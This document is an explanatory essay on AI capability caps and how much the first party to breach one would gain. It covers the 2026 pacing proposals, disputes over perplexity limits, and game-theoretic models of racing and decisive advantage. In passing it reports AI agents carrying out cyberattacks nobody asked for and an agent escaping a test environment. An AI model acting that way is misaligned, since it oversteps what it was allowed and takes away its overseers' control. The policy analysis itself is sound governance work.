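# How much the first party to breach an AI capability cap would gain

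## What an AI capability cap is and what counts as breaching it

An AI capability cap is an agreed upper limit on how capable AI systems may be, how much computing power may go into building them, or how fast they may be built. The parties may be companies or states. A party breaches the cap when it crosses the limit while the others still keep to it.

People who propose caps mostly want time, because AI systems are improving faster than the methods for understanding and controlling them. A developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and a cap avoids this by slowing everyone together. But a party that breached the cap while the others kept to it could get ahead of all of them. Whether a cap lasts depends in part on how much that party would gain.

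Developers build the leading models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems or writing software, and the training rewards good results. AI systems now do a growing share of this development work, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This is the main reason caps became a practical question in 2026.

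### The proposals of 2026

In June OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist called for an international body that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed (Altman and Pachocki 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). They added that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". A month later employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has gathered 1,386 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Their reason was that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

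Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic and had signed the statement, called for an actual slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. Progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, driven mainly by AI's ability to help build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei's plan has three steps:

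1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The second step requires the whole industry to take part, and it also requires government support because some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties. The third requires rival states to take part.

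The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei set out principles for legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". On the same day, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with a critique of the measure OpenAI had in mind.

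### Limits on computing power, pace and capability

These proposals differ in what they would limit. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours a ceiling on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. A company under such a ceiling would keep its chips and use them for other work, so it could also switch them back. Anyone enforcing the ceiling would have to see how each company divides its computing power, and that division is one of three quantities reported in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

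Another option is to limit the pace of development. Amodei's second essay contains the clearest example, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. Lifland estimated the effect of the longer period if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In the median case, AI good enough to automate AI research fully would arrive about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. The 14-day version, kept up throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week pretraining delay would set them back only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research carries on in the meantime. All of these estimates are very uncertain, but if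 a waiting period delays everyone who observes it by a few months, a party that ignored it while its rivals complied would gain a lead of roughly the same length.

The remaining option is to limit measured capability, and here OpenAI proposes a yardstick called perplexity. Take a text of N tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. At each position the model assigns some probability p to the token that actually comes next. Then

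log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (the sum of log p over all N tokens),

and perplexity is the exponential of that number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss", since it is the quantity that pretraining pushes down.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own scores on 22 November and argued that developers should all adopt the measure. Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some concrete milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, gave the idea the company's full backing. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than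 people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

OpenAI's published scores suggest how much a short breach could now be worth. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted a trend to the scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the newer rate, six months of progress that rivals did not match would equal about three and a half years at the old rate. However, the scores come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the apparent acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this concern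 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but doubts it.

### The dispute over perplexity

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but found three faults with using it as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, sets out these faults with figures.

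The first fault is that pretraining loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite capability measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training.

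Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat while giving up almost nothing, by changing how they train so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to something that does occur, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that, but would find it much harder to judge whether a change of training objective or an odd choice of training data was cheating.

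The third is that if the cap covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Tokens are also not a consistent unit across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. That lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

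None of this rules out the idea. Pachocki had written "perplexity and other measurements", and had conceded that scores are hard to compare across companies and leave out advances made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think an outside party could fairly easily build a common test set, and they support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure among several, alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The disagreement is about what else a capability cap has to measure. This matters for breaches because a party can improve anything the cap doesn't measure without breaking a rule.

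### Who has committed to what

| Measure | What it limits | Commitment so far |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly, but they make other limits checkable | Anthropic, unilaterally |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Pace | Anthropic, unilaterally |
| 14-day waiting period, as an experiment | Pace | Anthropic, unilaterally |
| September pause in training and testing top models | Pace | OpenAI, unilaterally |
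| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Pace | Proposed for legislation |
| Common limits based on perplexity | Measured capability | Proposed to other developers |
| Ceiling on research computing power | Computing power | Proposed by outside forecasters |

No measure in the table is a binding mutual cap. The nearest thing to a joint agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super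 Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala), but *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation. A cap that included China seemed even less likely. Within days of the signing, Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

### Open breach, secret breach and creep

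In an open breach, a party announces that it is leaving the agreement or releases a model that clearly exceeds the cap, so its rivals know at once. The breacher's head start, meaning how much time it is ahead by when its rivals resume full-speed development, is then only the time they take to restart plus any lead it gained by preparing beforehand.

In a secret breach, a company or government trains a model past the limit in its own data centres and keeps it for internal use, perhaps to speed up its own research. Developers already hold unreleased models, and OpenAI's perplexity chart includes one. The first mover could gain most from this kind of breach because its head start keeps growing until somebody finds out. This is also why Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step for verification.

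Creep has no single moment when a party crosses the cap. A party improves whatever the cap fails to measure, or reads an ambiguous rule in its own favour, and ends up well past what the others thought they had agreed. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight models, the capability of reasoning models at a fixed perplexity has risen about 52 per cent as fast as the best such models have improved overall, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If that carried over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. But every party can creep, and if all do so at about the same rate, none gains much on the others and the cap gradually loses its effect without anyone having clearly broken it.

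The gain from breaking a cap can also grow while the cap is in force. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies under a perplexity limit would go on discovering better training methods without using them. If a company then broke the limit, its AI capabilities could grow very fast, perhaps to nearly the level they would have reached without a cap. Its rivals might well have unused methods too, in which case they could follow almost as quickly once they noticed.

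### Companies and states

The prize is everything the first party to breach the cap gains compared with staying under it, before subtracting what it loses by breaching. It may differ between a company and a state. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman distinguish a commercial view of AI development, in which competition drives progress and gives people choice, from a national one, in which countries see the most capable systems as vital to their security. A company that breaches first can hope for customers, revenue and recruits, but it is still subject to a government. Amodei wants that government to have the power to block training runs as well as releases, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have complied with AI law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second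 Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A state has no such authority above it, and it may seek more than market share, up to a lead large and durable enough to impose its will on its rivals, which the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage.

The starting gaps also differ. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If an American company breached the cap, a few months' head start could therefore completely reorder the American companies without changing which country leads. A Chinese breach of the same length might close the gap between the countries. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a cap among American companies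 alone would probably not be enough. Amodei's second essay puts much less weight on international agreement.

### Four payoffs

Suppose there are only two parties, and each either keeps the cap or breaks it. Each party then faces four possible outcomes.

- **Both keep it.** Neither gains on the other, and both get time to make their systems safer. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give developers that time without costing them commercial advantage or costing the United States its lead.
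- **Both break it.** The race resumes. The two may end up roughly where they stood relative to each other, but without the extra time.
- **I break it alone.** I advance while the other party stands still, and I keep whatever the head start brings until it responds, or for good if it never catches up.
- **The other breaks it alone.** I have held back and fallen behind. OpenAI had a mild taste of this in September, when it paused work on its most capable models after an agent escaped a test environment, by its own account "at a real competitive cost".

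A party considering a breach compares its payoff from breaching while the others comply with its payoff if everyone complies. The cap is self-enforcing only if every party would lose more than it gained by breaching. The fear of complying while another party breaches recurs throughout the 2026 proposals, from the employees' statement onwards, but it is well founded only if the payoff from breaching alone is large enough to tempt somebody.

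## When a cap enforces itself

No higher authority can punish the United States or China for breaking a promise, and September's White House accord has no legal force. A cap without outside enforcement lasts only as long as the parties prefer to keep it. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), by the economist Lester Telser, analyzes dealings in which each party decides alone whether to continue, and no outsider judges violations or sets penalties. A party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of what it would gain by continuing. Telser applied this rule to a buyer and a seller who trade repeatedly, and to groups of sellers who could either collude or compete. Collusion is quite similar to a capability cap, since a cartel also requires rivals to hold back together when each could profit by cheating.

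In the book chapter *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, Telser (1987) described agreements in which the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers a violation. A party considering cheating therefore compares what it would gain with the future benefits it would lose after the other side found out. No third party rules on whether it broke the terms, or whether it did so on purpose, so in a case of creep each rival has to judge for itself whether the agreement is over.

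### The condition as a formula

Political scientists have applied the same reasoning to states. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) summarizes the argument that two states that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate if each threatens to retaliate against cheating and both care enough about their future dealings. For example, neither side shoots down the other's spy satellites, because the other could do the same in return. Researchers call the importance of those future dealings the "shadow of the future".

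To turn this into a formula, divide time into rounds, each as long as it takes a party to notice a breach and respond. Two parties again choose between keeping the cap and breaking it, this time in every round. Let

- K be what a party earns in a round when both keep the cap,
- T be what it earns in the round when it breaks the cap alone,
- R be what it earns in each round once both have gone back to racing.

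T is larger than K, and K is larger than R. Both parties follow a trigger strategy, in which each keeps the cap until the other breaks it and then races permanently. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff in this one.

A party that always keeps the cap earns K now, δK in the next round, δ²K in the one after, and so on:

K + δK + δ²K + … = K / (1 − δ).

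A party that breaks the cap earns T once and R from then on:

T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR / (1 − δ).

The cap holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives

T − K ≤ δ(K − R) / (1 − δ).

The left side is the one-off gain from the breach, and the right side is the present value of what the breacher loses in every later round. This is Telser's condition with the quantities filled in.

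In an illustrative case, cooperation yields 1 a round and the discount factor is 0.9, so keeping the cap is worth 1/0.1 = 10. A breach yields 3 in the first round and 0.4 in each later round, for a total of 3 + 0.9 × 0.4/0.1 = 6.6. The breacher would gain 2 in the first round and lose 5.4 over the later ones, so the cap holds. With these payoffs, it holds for any discount factor above about 0.77, but a company that is running out of money might well have a lower one.

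In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) had described much of this in words. Cooperation is more likely when states gain little by exploiting each other (a low T), gain a lot by cooperating (a high K) and suffer badly when neither cooperates (a low R). Jervis also listed how much a state loses when it is exploited and whether each side expects the other to cooperate. The formula omits both because it assumes that the other party complies.

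### When a breach can end the game

If the breach wins permanent dominance, still worth 3 a round, the breacher earns 3 in every round instead of only the first. The total is 30, three times the value of keeping the cap. The trigger strategy no longer deters a breach, because the other party can go back to racing but can't catch up.

In practice nobody would know in advance which of these two outcomes a breach would bring. If q is the chance of permanent dominance, breaching pays when

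30q + 6.6(1 − q) > 10,

which simplifies to 23.4q > 3.4, or q > 0.145. A chance of dominance above about 14.5 percent, roughly one in seven, is enough to break the cap. At that threshold the breacher will still most likely end up with 6.6 and regret what it did. It breaches anyway because the rare success is worth so much more than the usual failure costs.

The threshold is this low because a breacher that wins decisively can no longer be punished. Everything on the right side of Telser's condition comes from future rounds, and there are no future rounds once one party is dominant.

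Patience helps only a little here, though it is the usual remedy in repeated games. A party that cares about the distant future places a high value on lasting dominance as well as lasting cooperation. With the same payoffs, the threshold is 22.3 percent at a discount factor of 0.99, and it never rises above 23.1 percent however patient the party is. Doubling the value of dominance from 30 to 60 would lower the threshold to about 6.4 percent.

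Temporary dominance can also make a breach pay. A breacher that earned 3 a round for two rounds before its rival's response took effect would get 8.94 in total, less than the 10 it would get by complying. With three rounds, it would get 11.05.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, makes a similar argument without the arithmetic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do most or all of the thinking work that people do. The post says overfishing gets easier to control over time because the gain from cheating shrinks along with the fish stocks and the other fleets can retaliate next season. A lead in AI could instead grow with use, and in the most pessimistic models whoever gets there first locks in the win, so the others have no later chance to retaliate. The post adds that the argument holds even if these claims about the gain are false, as long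 as the people deciding whether to breach believe them.

The best counterargument, according to the post, is that the breacher collects the prize only if it keeps control of what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. In the worked example, suppose a breacher has a 30 percent chance of getting to a decisive capability first, but loses control of its system in half of those cases. Its chance of gaining dominance and keeping control is then 15 percent, just over the threshold. That calculation values losing control at 6.6, the same as an ordinary failed breach. If losing control is worth 0 instead, the expected value of breaching is about 9.1 and the cap holds.

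### RAND's model of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND built a simple model with separate rewards for reaching artificial general intelligence first and second. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risks, and neither sees the other's choice. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country at baseline has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

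This gives a country four possible expected payoffs. The last two columns show them for x = 0.2, A = 100 and c = 10, each with a different value for coming second.

| What the countries do | Expected payoff | If B = 40 | If B = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 90 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 78 | 86 |
| The other accelerates alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 42 | 74 |
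| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 60 | 80 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives the net gain from accelerating alone:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The term (0.5 − x) is how much accelerating raises a country's chance of being first, and (A − B) is how much better it is to be first than second. If the other country stays at baseline, a country gains by accelerating when the product of these two terms exceeds c.

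When B is 40, the product is 0.3 × 60 = 18. That is more than 10, so each country accelerates, and both end up with 60 when they could have had 70. When B is 80, the product is 0.3 × 20 = 6, and a country that expects the other to stay at baseline does better by staying there too. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game. A country stops gaining from accelerating alone once B reaches about 67, which means coming second is worth about two thirds as much as coming first.

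The temptation to breach depends on the difference between A and B. If AGI brought both countries enormous benefits, whoever built it, A and B would rise together and the temptation would stay the same. So a party that wants to judge the temptation has to consider what the runner-up would miss.

### From an accelerated race to a broken cap

RAND's model describes countries accelerating AI development, not breaching a cap. Countries that cooperate in the model still develop AI at a normal pace, and the model assumes that exactly one of the two countries will reach AGI. Under a cap set below AGI, neither would reach it while the cap held.

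This changes the first row of the table. Two countries that keep a cap get whatever the wait is worth to them, including the time to make their systems safer, rather than an even chance at A or B. A breach is more tempting than the formula implies if they value the wait at less than 0.5A + 0.5B, and less tempting if they value it at more.

The odds change too. A country at baseline keeps developing and might still win, but a country that keeps to a cap stops advancing, so x could be close to zero if the breach goes unanswered. With x = 0 and B = 80, the gain from accelerating is 0.5 × 20 = 10, which exactly equals c, so the case that looked fairly safe in the table is now borderline.

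*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds on the RAND work and models a moratorium on superintelligence directly. Each of two states either pauses completely or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning safely, and one state can start ahead. The result depends mostly on that harm, the winner's advantage and the gap between the states. If the harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is small, both race, most readily when they are nearly level. In between is a range where both would prefer a mutual pause but each fears pausing alone.

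The model of Roussel and colleagues can also produce an outcome that a model with identical countries can't. The leading state pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake. So the condition has to hold for each party separately, and the party that would lose less if the agreement ended may be the one that breaks it. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a catastrophe doesn't have to be as harmful for a mutual pause to be stable.

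### Repeating the game until AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round. AGI does not arrive in a given round with probability p, in which case the game continues. The countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both stay at baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

In the simpler version each country picks one pace and sticks to it until AGI arrives. Staying at baseline is then stable if

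((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With B = 40, the second bracket is 18 − 10 = 8. The per-round payoff from restraint then has to exceed the payoff from accelerating alone by about 0.9 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and by 8 if the chance is 50 percent.

In the other version the countries use a trigger strategy, and one act of acceleration leads both to accelerate for good. After cancelling the terms that appear on both sides, cooperation holds if

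c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what the breacher loses. It brings on the cost c, which it would otherwise have avoided, and gives up any advantage in interim returns that restraint had over racing. The right side is what it gains. Its better odds of being first matter only if AGI arrives in the one round before the other country responds, which has probability 1 − p. It may also earn some extra interim return in that round.

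Suppose first that the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. With B = 40, the condition becomes 10 > 18(1 − p). The trigger strategy can then sustain cooperation as long as the chance of AGI arriving within one round is below about 56 percent, even though the one-shot game with the same numbers was a prisoner's dilemma. The closer AGI is, the more likely a breach is to win something before the other side responds.

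The interim returns can overturn this result. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is stable for a high enough p as long as C exceeds D, meaning the countries earn more from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration while they wait. They may not. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose profits rise with their own capability and fall, by less, with their rival's. When the firms advance together, both earn more until a disaster strikes. In RAND's terms, D would then exceed C. If p is 0.9 and mutual acceleration brings in 1 more per round than restraint, the left side of the condition drops from 10 to 1. That is less than the 1.8 the breacher gains from the better odds alone, so cooperation fails.

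Trigger strategies also fail if both sides know when the game will end. Neither side has anything to lose by defecting in the last round, so both will. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn any reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues therefore find that a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed, known number of rounds leads to defection throughout.

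### Seeing the breach and answering it

The trigger works only if somebody notices the breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as capability gets further ahead of safety. If each firm can see the other's capability at all times and respond at once, and the risk is not too high, the two can pace themselves permanently if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each as racing. The one-off gain T does not affect this condition because the breacher has no time to earn it. T matters again if a firm can develop in secret for a while, and at intermediate levels of risk, pacing then lasts only if that period is short enough.

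The threat to resume development after a breach also has to be believable. Racing again would hurt the injured party too, so the other side may doubt that it would do so. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which a breach that goes undetected for too long can no longer be punished. A country that discovers a breach in time can either restart its own development or keep waiting. Restarting is worthwhile if the strategic control it would recover, weighted by the chance of surviving the race, exceeds the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to everything else it values. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the weighted gain in control is 1.2 and the added cost and danger total 0.8, so the threat is believable.

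This can change when the race is very dangerous, even though that danger gives the countries a reason to want a cap. Gan also runs the game with the risks of a scenario in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leading country would rather keep waiting than join such a race, even after catching its rival cheating, so its threat to race is empty and no amount of monitoring deters a breach. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months.

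Fudenberg and Koh's result is more hopeful when risk is high. In their model, a firm that broke away would expose its own future profits to the disaster, so above a certain level of risk it prefers to keep pacing even if it could cheat undetected. The two results differ because of who bears the danger when one side breaches and the other doesn't respond. Gan assumes that one country advancing alone runs a lower risk than two countries racing and wins full control if it succeeds, so the breach remains tempting.

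### Why racing can continue even when the condition holds

Telser's condition applies when a party expects the other to comply. A party that expects a breach may do better by breaching too. In RAND's example with B = 80, a country whose rival accelerates gets 80 by accelerating too and only 74 by holding back. The outcome is stable if both countries stay at baseline or if both accelerate, although everyone is worse off when both accelerate.

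The payoffs also determine how much trust is necessary. Let s be the probability that the other country stays at baseline. Staying at baseline is the better choice if s is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. That ratio is 6/10 here, so a country has to be more than 60 percent confident that its rival will do the same. With B = 40 the ratio is 1.8, and no degree of confidence would be enough. Shrinking the prize first removes the temptation to cheat on a compliant rival, and shrinking it further reduces the trust that compliance requires.

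A larger c would also reduce the trust required, but in RAND's model it could not remove the racing outcome. Once one country accelerates, both bear the cost whatever the other does, so the cost no longer affects the other's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) centres its argument about the AGI race on this point. When a cost falls equally on all players, it cancels out of their decisions, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether they race.

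That depends on the assumption that holding back alone doesn't make anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, holding back alone does make people safer, because the danger comes from the most capable system and the leading firm can reduce it by slowing down. In one of their examples, the outcome depends on the effective risk, a single number summarising how dangerous it is to race. Below 0.5, permanent pacing fails. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either pace or race. Above 1, always racing is no longer stable, because the leading firm would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

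Expectations matter most in the middle range. At an effective risk of 0.9, two level firms that pace together get a payoff of 0.4 for each unit of their current profit, and two that race get about 0.345, so both would prefer to pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, slightly less than if it had kept racing too. It can't bring about mutual pacing by slowing down first. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in Gan's game, even when the countries could support a pause.

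To move from one outcome to the other, the parties have to agree on terms. Fearon points out that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, since it will have to live with them for longer. The terms of a capability cap include what to measure and where to set the limit, and each choice favours some developers over others. The parties may go on racing while they argue over these terms, even if all of them would comply with a cap once it was in place.

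## Decisive advantage, lasting dominance and temporary lead

In the worked example of a breach that could end the game, the breacher either failed or won permanent dominance worth 3 a round. Actual outcomes would be less clear-cut. The first party to breach the cap might be able to dictate terms to every rival, grow richer than them year after year, or just have the best model for a few months. People call all of these "winning the race", though they are worth very different amounts.

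### From a head start to domination

A first-mover advantage is the smallest of these gains. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines it as an initial, time-limited lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. A company whose model is the best on the market for six months has this kind of lead. It can win customers and recruits in that time, and may keep some of them after competitors catch up.

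Sytsma's term "decisive economic advantage" describes a lead that reinforces itself. Better AI raises the leader's income, the income pays for more hardware and wider use, and wider use improves the AI. The gap widens until nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance "on relevant strategic timescales". This differs from a first-mover advantage in that the lead must be growing, so even a small lead can be decisive if it compounds. Sytsma adds that a decisive economic advantage does not imply an ability to coerce anyone, and that it can end. The claim that it can end is in tension with the report's preface, which calls falling behind "essentially permanent".

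The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder "achieve complete world domination". Mateusz's *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes this definition and notes that advocates of racing usually mean the same thing when they use other terms. The definition covers only the ability to dominate, so a party with no wish to rule the world can still have such an advantage. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

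Bostrom's wording doesn't specify how much harm the dominant party may suffer in achieving domination, or how long domination must last. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, under which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and can sustain that position indefinitely. This requires reducing the harm it expects from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level. A state that could conquer the world only by losing its own largest cities might meet Bostrom's definition but would not meet this one. According to Patell and Guest, Coates thinks that even sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, uses a purely military definition, a state's ability to disable all other nuclear arsenals at once without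 suffering unacceptable damage in return.

A party can also have a decisive advantage and still lose a lot by using it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a negligible chance of failing against any adversary, and reserves "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a position in which success would also require almost no sacrifice. The United States might be certain to prevail over China and still prefer not to try. A confrontation would divert resources from the United States' own very fast growth and sacrifice trade, and if some Chinese warheads survived, it would put American cities at risk.

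Having to subdue rivals reduces the temptation to breach. In the worked example, dominance was worth 30, and a breach was worthwhile if it had more than about a 14.5 percent chance of bringing dominance. If subduing rivals reduced that value by 10, the threshold would rise to about 25 percent.

### Gap, power and duration

"Winning the race" combines three separate questions: how large the capability gap is, whether the leader can turn it into power over others, and how long it lasts. The definitions differ in which of these they cover.

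| Outcome | Gap in capability | Power over rivals | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Any size | None required | Limited |
| Decisive economic advantage | Any size at first, then growing | None required | Long, but it can end |
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom) | Whatever domination takes | Complete domination | Unspecified |
| Decisive strategic advantage (Coates) | Whatever control takes | Control in every domain, with tolerable retaliation | Indefinite |
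| Overwhelming strategic advantage (Delaney) | Whatever it takes to win cheaply | Near-certain success at negligible cost | Unspecified |

Delaney argues that China would probably keep its place in the world if its AI systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones. Delaney sees no threshold at which the United States would gain supremacy merely by reaching superintelligence a week before China.

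A large capability gap may still bring little power. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, which all failed against much weaker opponents, and to North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have met most attempts at contact with violence. The island is a weak example, as Mateusz partly concedes, because outsiders have little to gain there. A modern army could certainly take it if nobody minded how many islanders died. The case does illustrate that the gap a state needs depends on how much harm it is willing to do.

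*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a possible "phase change" after which the leader could hold or extend its lead indefinitely. Patell and Guest also consider that America's adversaries might expect an American decisive advantage to be temporary, because they would eventually catch up in AI or gain some other kind of strength. A temporary advantage cannot strictly meet the definition that Patell and Guest adopt, but it could still be reason enough to break a cap, since three rounds of dominance were enough to make a breach worthwhile in the worked example.

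### Hard cases

Suppose a state has ten times its rival's income, but the rival could still destroy several of its cities with nuclear weapons. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the richer state meets Sytsma's definition, because the gap could be shrinking or growing. The richer state does not have a decisive strategic advantage in Coates's sense. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explain in an interview with 80,000 Hours that fear of nuclear retaliation has long made it difficult for states to impose their preferences on nuclear-armed rivals. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could change this. Even without dominance, though, having ten times a rival's income would be a very large gain.

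A company six months ahead of its competitors has a first-mover advantage over them, but it cannot dominate the world while its own government can overrule it and take over its models. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made this point in the discussion under KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. The exception would be a company that first used its AI to gain control of the government.

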